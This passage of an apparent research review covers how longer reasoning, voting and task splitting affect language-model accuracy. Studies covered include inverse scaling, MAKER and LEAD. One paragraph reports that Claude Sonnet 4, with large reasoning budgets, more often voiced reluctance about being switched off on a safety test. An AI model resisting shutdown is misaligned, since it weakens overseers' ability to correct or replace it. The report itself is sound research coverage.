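In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models perform worse. They tested three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open models (Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1).

The researchers varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the controlled setup, they gave the Claude and open models a token budget, told them to use all of it, and added phrases such as "think harder". For the OpenAI models, they used the built-in effort levels. In the natural setup, they didn't mention a budget. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

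Gema and colleagues tested four families of tasks, the first of which was simple counting with distractions. In one question, you have an apple and an orange, and according to a friend's riddle there is a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious and a Navel. The task is to say how many fruits you have. Other questions used Python snippets as the distraction. The answer was always two. Claude models did worse as they reasoned for longer, because they kept returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use them.

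The OpenAI models mostly resisted these distractions but were prone to a different mistake. Gema and colleagues disguised some trivial questions as famous puzzles, for example by mentioning the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asking how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

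In the second family of tasks, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. In the real data, grades correlated with hours of study at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but much weaker predictors. Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with larger reasoning budgets, while Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their actual grades removed the problem for almost all of them.

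The third family consisted of 200 logic puzzles in which a model must combine many clues to work out, say, who lives where. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the longest answers, the models often tried every possible arrangement and questioned sound deductions.

The fourth family consisted of 15 existing tests of attitudes relevant to AI safety. In one, the model is asked how it feels about a plan to unplug it because a better assistant is available. The table shows some of the largest changes on the counting questions, along with two models' results on the unplugging test.

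| Test and model | Setup | Short or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractions, Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, Python distractions, Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Accepts being switched off, Sonnet 4 | Controlled | 60% | 47% |
| Accepts being switched off, o3 | Controlled | 72% | 76% |

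Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often expressed reluctance about being switched off, usually because it would no longer be able to help people. Gema and colleagues interpret this cautiously. The model often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated, no other model showed a consistent decline on this test, and most results on the other safety tests were flat or noisy. The test also measures only what a model writes in reply to a question, which may differ from what it would do.

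Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high however long the models reasoned. So the study shows that longer reasoning can be harmful on surprisingly easy questions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Does the length cause the errors?

A model that gets confused may both write more and answer wrongly, so long answers could be less accurate even if length itself does no harm. Comparing five answers to the same question rules out harder questions as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out confusion, because a model may misread a clue in one attempt and not in another.

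This objection applies less to the controlled setup, where Gema and colleagues averaged all the answers given under each budget, so a confused answer counted towards the same average however long it became. Claude's accuracy on the counting questions still fell with larger budgets, as did Opus 4's on the grades. Claude's counting accuracy also fell in a third setup, where the researchers gave the models a budget but told them they didn't need to use it all. That makes it less likely that the decline came from models padding their reasoning to fill the budget.

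Other results look much more like confusion. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% and the decline of all nine models on the logic puzzles appeared only in the natural setup. When the researchers assigned budgets, o3-mini and Sonnet 3.7 solved more puzzles with more reasoning, and Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered.

Later work supports both readings of long answers. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate. Reading the answers showed that a long one typically followed an early critical mistake, such as choosing the wrong method, from which the model rarely recovered. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds that the share of failed steps in an answer predicts errors more consistently than its length does. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares answers that follow the same plan. For one small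 Qwen model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across ordinary samples, but for most reasoning models tested, length made almost no difference once the plan was fixed. Length can still be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause errors, and MAKER, a system for tasks with very many steps, uses it as one.

Some graphs of accuracy against budget also exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that researchers often average only the chains of reasoning still running at each budget. Suppose 60 easy problems finish within 2,000 tokens and 95% of the answers are right, while 40 hard ones run to 10,000 tokens and half are right. Accuracy is 77% over all the chains but 50% over those still running after 2,000 tokens, so the graph falls steeply even though no answer has got worse.

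As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tests on the newest models. *Argo-Bench* and *CaveBench* show that models can still score lower at higher effort, but they use different tasks, and some of the declines are small.

### Abandoning correct answers

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answer to each problem as its token budget grew. They used budget forcing to test s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

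| Tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain came early, and both models lost a little at the end. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which R1-32B changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake. In the remaining 10, its writing became repetitive or unfocused.

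These cases suggest that abandoning correct answers is a real failure, but the study's count of how often it happens is hard to believe. Zhou and colleagues report that from 12,000 tokens onwards, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55. With one answer for each of 60 problems, R1-32B had only about 33 correct answers to lose at 12,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by just 0.9 points.

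Budget forcing may also create some of the problem, since adding "Wait" can suggest to a model that its answer is wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that forced reasoning helps at first and then becomes repetitive and less accurate. To test whether forcing causes the decline, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 R1-32B answers that ran past 8,000 tokens without forcing. These were about as accurate as forced answers of similar length, and their accuracy also fell with length. But the unforced answers came mostly from harder problems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

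### Random and systematic errors

Combining more answers can cancel a model's random errors, but not the systematic ones that it makes every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance changes with the length of reasoning. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers then added up both quantities over all questions and calculated

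error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes each time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent. The measure is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model makes fewer errors overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 answers per question. Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning, across science, programming and AI safety. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were clearly less consistent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

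Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy, and they slightly reduced the random share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may give models more opportunity to backtrack and correct themselves. As in the logic puzzles, the answers a model happens to make long are a poor guide to the effect of giving it more time.

Averaging several answers reduces random error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. If long reasoning gives scattered results on a question, some of the compute may therefore be better used on a few separate attempts. This is harder for an agent acting in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

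### When to stop

A good stopping rule has to compare the chance that the model's answer would be right if it stopped now with the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* calls the first the "commitment" and the second the "verdict". Stopping improves accuracy when the commitment is higher. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right after more reasoning should stop if its current chance is 80% and continue if it is 30%. A detector that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives 60% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

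A program can check what a model would answer partway through its reasoning by copying the reasoning so far, closing it, and asking for an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares rules for when to stop reasoning, which use these trial answers and other signals. Some rules stop the model when it is confident in its trial answer or when that confidence jumps. Others use redundant steps or the model's internal activity as signals. Many of these rules put no limit on how often they stop the model at the wrong moment. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) sets its thresholds with a statistical method that guarantees such a limit, and can also end the reasoning on problems that look too difficult to solve.

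These methods tend to save compute more than they improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' rule detects phrases such as "let me reconsider", changes in the provisional answer and falling confidence. It reached 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the compute. For R1-32B, 97% of the peak is about 54.1%, slightly lower than the 54.9% the model got with the full 16,000 tokens, so the rule recovered none of the accuracy the model had lost by reasoning for too long. A fixed limit of 8,000 tokens did almost as well, at 53.8%. Stopping at 12,000 tokens would have recovered the whole average loss, but that was only 0.9 points.

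A single token limit for all problems is a compromise between easy and hard ones. On the MATH-500 benchmark, R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters most on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. It makes little difference on easy questions, which the model usually answers correctly, or on the very hardest, which it almost never gets right. Ideally, the extra tokens would therefore go mainly to the questions in between, if they could be identified.

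### Dividing a budget among questions

Models are bad at deciding for themselves how much to reason about each problem. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems, with a single token budget for the whole exam and the points for each problem stated. A good test-taker would prioritize problems that earn many points for little work. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given, and the points had almost no effect on how much they reasoned about each one.

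Five of the models, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, seriously attempted 80% of the problems in the short exams but only 40% in the longest ones. In one set of ten-problem exams, the seven models used 32% of their reasoning on problems that they couldn't solve even when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. When the hardest problems were worth the fewest points, putting them first instead of last lowered the two strongest models' scores by 16 to 19 percentage points.

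Fan and colleagues also tried giving each problem an equal share of the budget in a separate prompt. With 20 problems, all seven models did better this way, by 5.0 points on average. With five problems, the models averaged 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves. Separate prompts also stop the problems from interfering with one another, so poor budgeting may not explain the whole difference. In the longest exams, telling those same five models to plan their budget raised the share of problems they seriously attempted from 40% to 54%, but they still largely ignored how many points each problem was worth.

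Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to choose an effort level after reading a task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and move to the highest only if an external check rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% at its top setting to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 30.5%. Success rates rose for all eight models, but four cost more to run this way.

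Part of this gain comes from having two attempts. If the check is reliable, the process succeeds whenever either the low-effort or the high-effort run succeeds, so it can't do worse than the high-effort run alone. Comparing the process with two high-effort runs, using the same check, would show how much of the gain comes from varying the effort.

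## Do errors pile up when a task is cut into very small steps?

More compute also makes it possible to split a task into many short model calls, each doing one small step, instead of using one long call. No call has to reason for long, but there are more chances for error. Suppose a task has s steps, each step is right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The task then succeeds with probability pˢ. If p is 99%, a model completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

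By the same formula, a small improvement in p can greatly increase the number of steps a worker can complete. The number it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that models whose scores on short tests have almost stopped rising may still be getting much better at long tasks.

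The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. Real models don't fit these assumptions well.

### Repeating one's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan, because each word determined the next step.

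Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on.

To test whether the growing length of the conversation explained this decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that none, some or all were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect on that turn. The models made more errors as the researchers inserted more, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum may be likely.

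Larger models coped better with long conversations, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. Letting Qwen3 models reason before each answer removed the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results, because the checks took up space and contained mistakes. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where the next turn needs only the latest figure, but many tasks depend on much earlier steps.

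It is harder to tell how common self-conditioning is in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of AI agents' failed runs and estimated that about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled it. They judged these by hand, and people can disagree about which steps in such tasks were mistakes.

Whether errors pile up also depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter that went up by one at every step, and the counter stayed accurate over task lengths at which the running total went wrong.

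Reasoning models can carry out many more steps than models that answer without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. Those models are from 2025, but newer ones still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which a series of mechanical events has to work. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with only a few stages. The drop was much smaller when the same model worked inside the Codex programming tool.

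### Errors within one long answer

The formula pˢ also describes a single long answer badly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on repetitive tasks such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, using about 200,000 prompts. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up, and that a visible mistake occurs only when the total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, this gives an accuracy of

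a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Both r and q depend on the model and the prompt. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one.

When q is 2, the accuracy formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With an invented noise rate r of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length c = 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A chain of independent steps with the same 63% accuracy at length 100 would be 80% accurate at length 50 and 40% accurate at length 200.

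This difference affects whether cutting up a task is worthwhile. If errors are independent, splitting a 100-step answer into two calls of 50 steps gains nothing, because each call is right about 80% of the time and both are right about 63% of the time, the same as for a single call. On Raju and Netrapalli's curve, two fresh calls of 50 steps would both be right 96% of the time. They did not test such a split, but the calculation shows how short calls could be more reliable even without voting or checking.

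### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to its extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one answer usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

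MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which a program puts into the prompt for the next call. The prompt includes nothing else from earlier calls, so the model has no record of past mistakes to imitate. Players in Ought's programming relay sometimes needed their whole ten minutes to read what others had done, but in MAKER the position and the last move contain everything the next call needs from earlier work.

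MAKER also chooses every move by vote, sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Finally, before counting responses, MAKER discards any that are too long or have the wrong format and generates replacements. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model that becomes confused early on tends to ramble. In one sample, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it found three legal moves where the procedure allowed only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

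To work out how large k has to be, Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right answer always races against a single wrong one. The right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

so all s steps succeed with probability

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Success on the whole puzzle | Average votes per move |
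|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more compute and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each additional vote in the lead makes a wrong move 99 times rarer, so a puzzle 99 times as long needs only about one more vote. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total compute grows in proportion to s ln s. Engineers rely on a similar principle when they build dependable circuits from unreliable parts.

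Sinha and colleagues tried voting on every turn of the running total with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and saw only marginal gains. Their voters were all given the same history, including the same earlier mistakes. MAKER's voters get no history, which may be partly why voting worked so much better there.

### Why not give each call more steps?

Fewer, longer calls might seem cheaper, but they make voting harder. If a call covers m steps, it gets all of them right with probability pᵐ, and its answer adds to the right side's total only if every step matches. In a very long call, nearly every answer contains some mistake, and the mistakes differ, so hardly any two answers agree. If c is the cost of generating one step, the total cost is about

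c·s·k / [pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)].

The term pᵐ⁻¹ makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of steps per call. When p is 0.99, putting 10 steps in each call multiplies the cost by 1.1, 100 steps by 2.7, and 1,000 steps by about 23,000. (A smaller k is enough when there are fewer calls, but this saves little by comparison.)

This is a strong argument against very long calls but a weak one against calls of five or ten steps. The formula includes only the cost of generating steps, not the cost of rereading the same instructions in every call, which longer calls would reduce. It also assumes that errors within a call are independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found that they aren't.

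### What the run tested

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random moves from the puzzle to estimate p and the likely cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model that doesn't do long reasoning, and set k to 3. Its error rate on responses of normal length was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle with k = 2 and a 99.9% chance with k = 3.

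MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It settled most of them with the first three votes, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. On that step, the model often mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and proposed moving disk 13 there, when it should have moved disk 2. Two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published proposed this same move but described the resulting position differently. They therefore counted as separate candidates, and the right answer had to get three votes ahead of each one. If they had matched, their votes would have been added together, and the right answer's lead would have been smaller.

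Discarding suspicious responses probably helped with steps like this. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, but they were too rare to change the overall error rate much. Discarding helped more by reducing the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the whole puzzle should have had only one or two such moves. It had many more when the program tried to repair badly formatted responses, and fewer when it discarded them. So the model's errors were partly correlated even on this very uniform task.

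The run tested only whether the model could follow instructions. Every prompt gave the full strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues also decided what counted as a step. They chose the puzzle to study long execution on its own, and they acknowledge that a short program could solve it. Because they knew the right move at every position, they could measure p and choose k beforehand, which would be much harder on a task with unknown answers.

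### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

MAKER's formula uses the same p for every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, March 2026) showed what happens when a few steps are much harder than the rest, using a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. As in the MAKER run, the prompt supplied the strategy.

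On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 on, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at n = 15. These are hard steps, meaning the worker's most likely answer is wrong.

Voting on steps, like voting on whole questions, tends to hurt when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and one such step is enough to limit accuracy on the whole task. For example, a 195-step puzzle might have 194 steps that the model gets right 99% of the time and one that it gets right 40% of the time, always giving the same wrong answer otherwise.

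| Lead required (k) | All 194 ordinary steps right | The hard step right | Whole puzzle right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 40% | 6% |
| 2 | 98% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 2% | 2% |

At first, voting helps because it prevents errors on the ordinary steps. After that, more votes just make the model more consistently wrong on the hard step. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy similarly rose and then fell when they used voting on whole benchmarks, but there the loss was confined to the difficult questions. In a chain, a wrong answer on the hard step spoils the work done on the other steps.

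In Checkers Jumping, the models usually picked the right move and then made a mistake in writing down the new position. o4-mini tended to leave a checker out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue ones. With 32 votes per step, o4-mini did about as well at choosing and carrying out moves as when it was told the move and only had to carry it out. Voting had removed most of the errors in choosing moves but left the copying errors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, since the disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers and models rarely miscount them. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, some steps are hard because of how the task is written down and not because of the task itself.

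Different models also had trouble with largely different steps. This is more encouraging than the multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues, where models often gave the same wrong answers. It suggests that a panel of different models might get past some hard steps, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test one.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when it seems unsure. For each step, the program asks the model for several one-step answers, usually n, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight steps, once from the current position and once from the position before it. The eight-step answer that starts one position back begins with the step already settled, and if it contradicts that step, the program discards it and asks again. Each remaining answer counts as one vote on the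 current step, and voting continues until one candidate leads by three votes.

This can work because a step that is hard at the start of a call may be easy in the middle of one. On the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when a call began at that step, 74% when the call began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two or three steps earlier.

The 74% figure also shows why discarding contradictory answers helps. In the calls that began one step earlier, GPT-5.2 also got the first step right 74% of the time, and when it did, it usually got the following steps right too. Discarding the answers with a wrong first step should therefore leave mostly right ones, as long as the step the process has already settled is correct.

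Pushkin and Abbé ran each method 50 times on each puzzle. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method solved the whole puzzle. The voting method required a lead of three votes.

| Model and puzzle size (n) | Moves | One step per call | One step per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
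| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with n = 14, never with n = 15, and almost always with n = 16. If errors simply piled up with length, success would fall steadily. This pattern makes more sense if only some sizes happen to contain a hard step.

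LEAD did at least as well as voting in ten of the eleven cases and worse in one, Qwen3 at n = 14. It also used far more compute. For o4-mini at n = 13, it used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. For GPT-5.2 at n = 14, it used almost five times as many tokens as voting but could not improve the success rate, because voting already succeeded every time.

LEAD can also fail at its first stage if the one-step answers all contain the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé say that this would have happened often enough to bring the success rate close to zero for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16. For those two puzzles they used 70 initial votes per step instead of n. This made false agreement much rarer but raised LEAD's token use for GPT-5.2 to 43.5 million, 21 times that of voting. They knew more votes were needed because they had measured the error rate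 on every step, but someone with an unfamiliar task would not know how many were enough.

Combining answers from different starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76% to zero. The rate was 28% when the model didn't look beyond the current step, and 52% when the program kept contradictory answers.

The voting method in these tests left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious responses, so they don't show exactly how MAKER would have done. A missing checker doesn't necessarily make a response long or badly formatted, though, so the rule might not have caught it. The results also count against making every call as small as possible. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when each call could cover as many steps as the model wanted than when each call covered only one. (This comparison didn't involve voting.)

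*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar benefit from looking ahead in planning tasks. Agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that compared whole future paths often did.

### Tasks whose steps nobody supplies

In most real work, someone has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at this with multiplication. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the answers, and other agents voted on the proposals. The agents split the smaller problems the same way, down to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest ones and combined the results, voting at each stage. With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, larger votes raised accuracy to 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on products of two six-digit numbers.

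This shows that agents can find a workable way to split a task and that voting can improve their choice. But long multiplication is a standard procedure that appears many times in models' training data, and the problems were tiny compared with the million-step puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues call the results preliminary, and *InfiAgent* (2026) judges that MAKER's usefulness for open-ended research "remains limited".

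Web browsing is a harder test because an agent has to work out each action from what is on the page. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b propose several actions at every step, such as clicking a button or typing into a form. Another model grouped equivalent proposals, and the agent carried out the action proposed most often. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

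| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks, generating 20 proposals per step instead of one used about 21 times as many tokens and completed a third fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues think votes for the same action were probably still split between different wordings. That problem hardly arises in the Towers of Hanoi, where two correct answers are always identical. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from single runs judged by a language model, but the score fell each time the number of proposals increased.

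Replacing the vote with a judgement worked better. When another call to the same model chose among five proposals, success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 20.2% to 27.4%, and a vote among ten such judges reached 30.7%. On WebArena-Lite, ten judges scored 44.6% but twenty scored only 42.0%. Lee and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected a correct action that nearly all the proposals shared. They therefore designed a version that calls a judge only when the proposals disagree, much as LEAD looks ahead only when its first answers differ. This version scored up to 11.8% higher than majority voting and used fewer tokens than methods that use the same amount of compute on every step.

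Voting on complete runs avoids comparing single actions, but it also does little for agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Agents often took the same wrong action early, and every run then led to the same wrong answer. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding whether to answer at all. For three of the four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left about two in five questions unanswered.

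Some systems do succeed on tasks they have to break up themselves. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a phone. Its system, Minitap, has one agent that plans sub-tasks and others that carry them out. Like MAKER, Minitap gives each agent only the information it needs. But its sub-tasks are larger than single steps, and it checks on the screen whether each action worked, which can expose a mistake that every voter would have made.

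## Does splitting sub-questions further help?

A worker who receives a sub-question can split it again and pass the parts on, as the copies do in Ought's thought experiment. Each extra level makes the sub-questions smaller, but it also creates more chances for error and more answers to combine. Whether another level is worthwhile depends mainly on how much easier each split makes the sub-questions.

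### When every piece has to be right

Suppose a process splits every question in two, down to some depth d, and workers answer only the questions at the bottom. These are the leaves of the tree, and there are 2ᵈ of them. If the final answer needs every leaf to be right, errors are independent and combining the answers never fails, then leaves with accuracy r give the whole tree an accuracy of

r^(2ᵈ).

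This is the formula for a chain of steps, except that the number of steps doubles with each level. In the table, a worker who answers the whole question directly is right 70% of the time. The third column applies if leaves are 95% accurate at every depth, and the last two apply if smaller questions are easier.

| Depth | Leaves | Tree, with 95% leaves | Accuracy of easier leaves | Tree, with easier leaves |
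|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 8 | 66% | 97% | 78% |
| 4 | 16 | 44% | 97% | 61% |

With leaf accuracy at 95%, the first split raises overall accuracy well above 70%. The second split loses about half of that gain, and at depth 3 accuracy is lower than it would be from answering directly. If the leaves get easier with each split, accuracy peaks at depth 2 and then falls, because the third split makes them only slightly easier.

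To see how much easier they have to get, consider a single leaf that a worker gets right with probability r. A split replaces it with two smaller questions, each of which a worker gets right with probability s. Both have to be right, so the split helps only if s² is greater than r. If the original leaf has an error rate of e, each new leaf needs an error rate below

1 − √(1 − e),

which is approximately e/2 when e is small. So each further two-way split has to cut the error per leaf roughly in half just to break even. An error rate of 5% has to fall below 2.53%, and one of 30% below 16.3%. A split into ten parts has to cut the error per leaf to about a tenth.

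The condition is stricter if the aggregator makes mistakes. If it combines correct answers correctly with probability c, splitting helps only when cs² is greater than r. With r at 95% and c at 98%, the error per leaf has to fall from 5% to about 1.5%. If c is below r, splitting can't help even when every leaf is perfect.

Voting can make the leaves more accurate without splitting them further. If three independent workers, each 95% accurate, vote on every leaf and there are two possible answers, leaf accuracy rises to 99.3% and the accuracy of the depth-3 tree in the table rises from 66% to 94%. But voting lowers accuracy on leaves that workers usually get wrong. Also, unlike this tree, many tasks don't need every leaf to be correct. A search for one document can succeed even if most workers find nothing. In Ought's claim trees, however, a single failed step was enough to reject a claim.

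### Early tests with language models

EleutherAI, an open research group, used GPT-3 to test factored cognition on arithmetic. In one task, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either directly or by rewriting the expression one operation at a time. In another, each function was defined in terms of several values of an earlier function, and separate calls to GPT-3 worked out which values were needed and combined them.

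| Depth of problem | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Branching, split up | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
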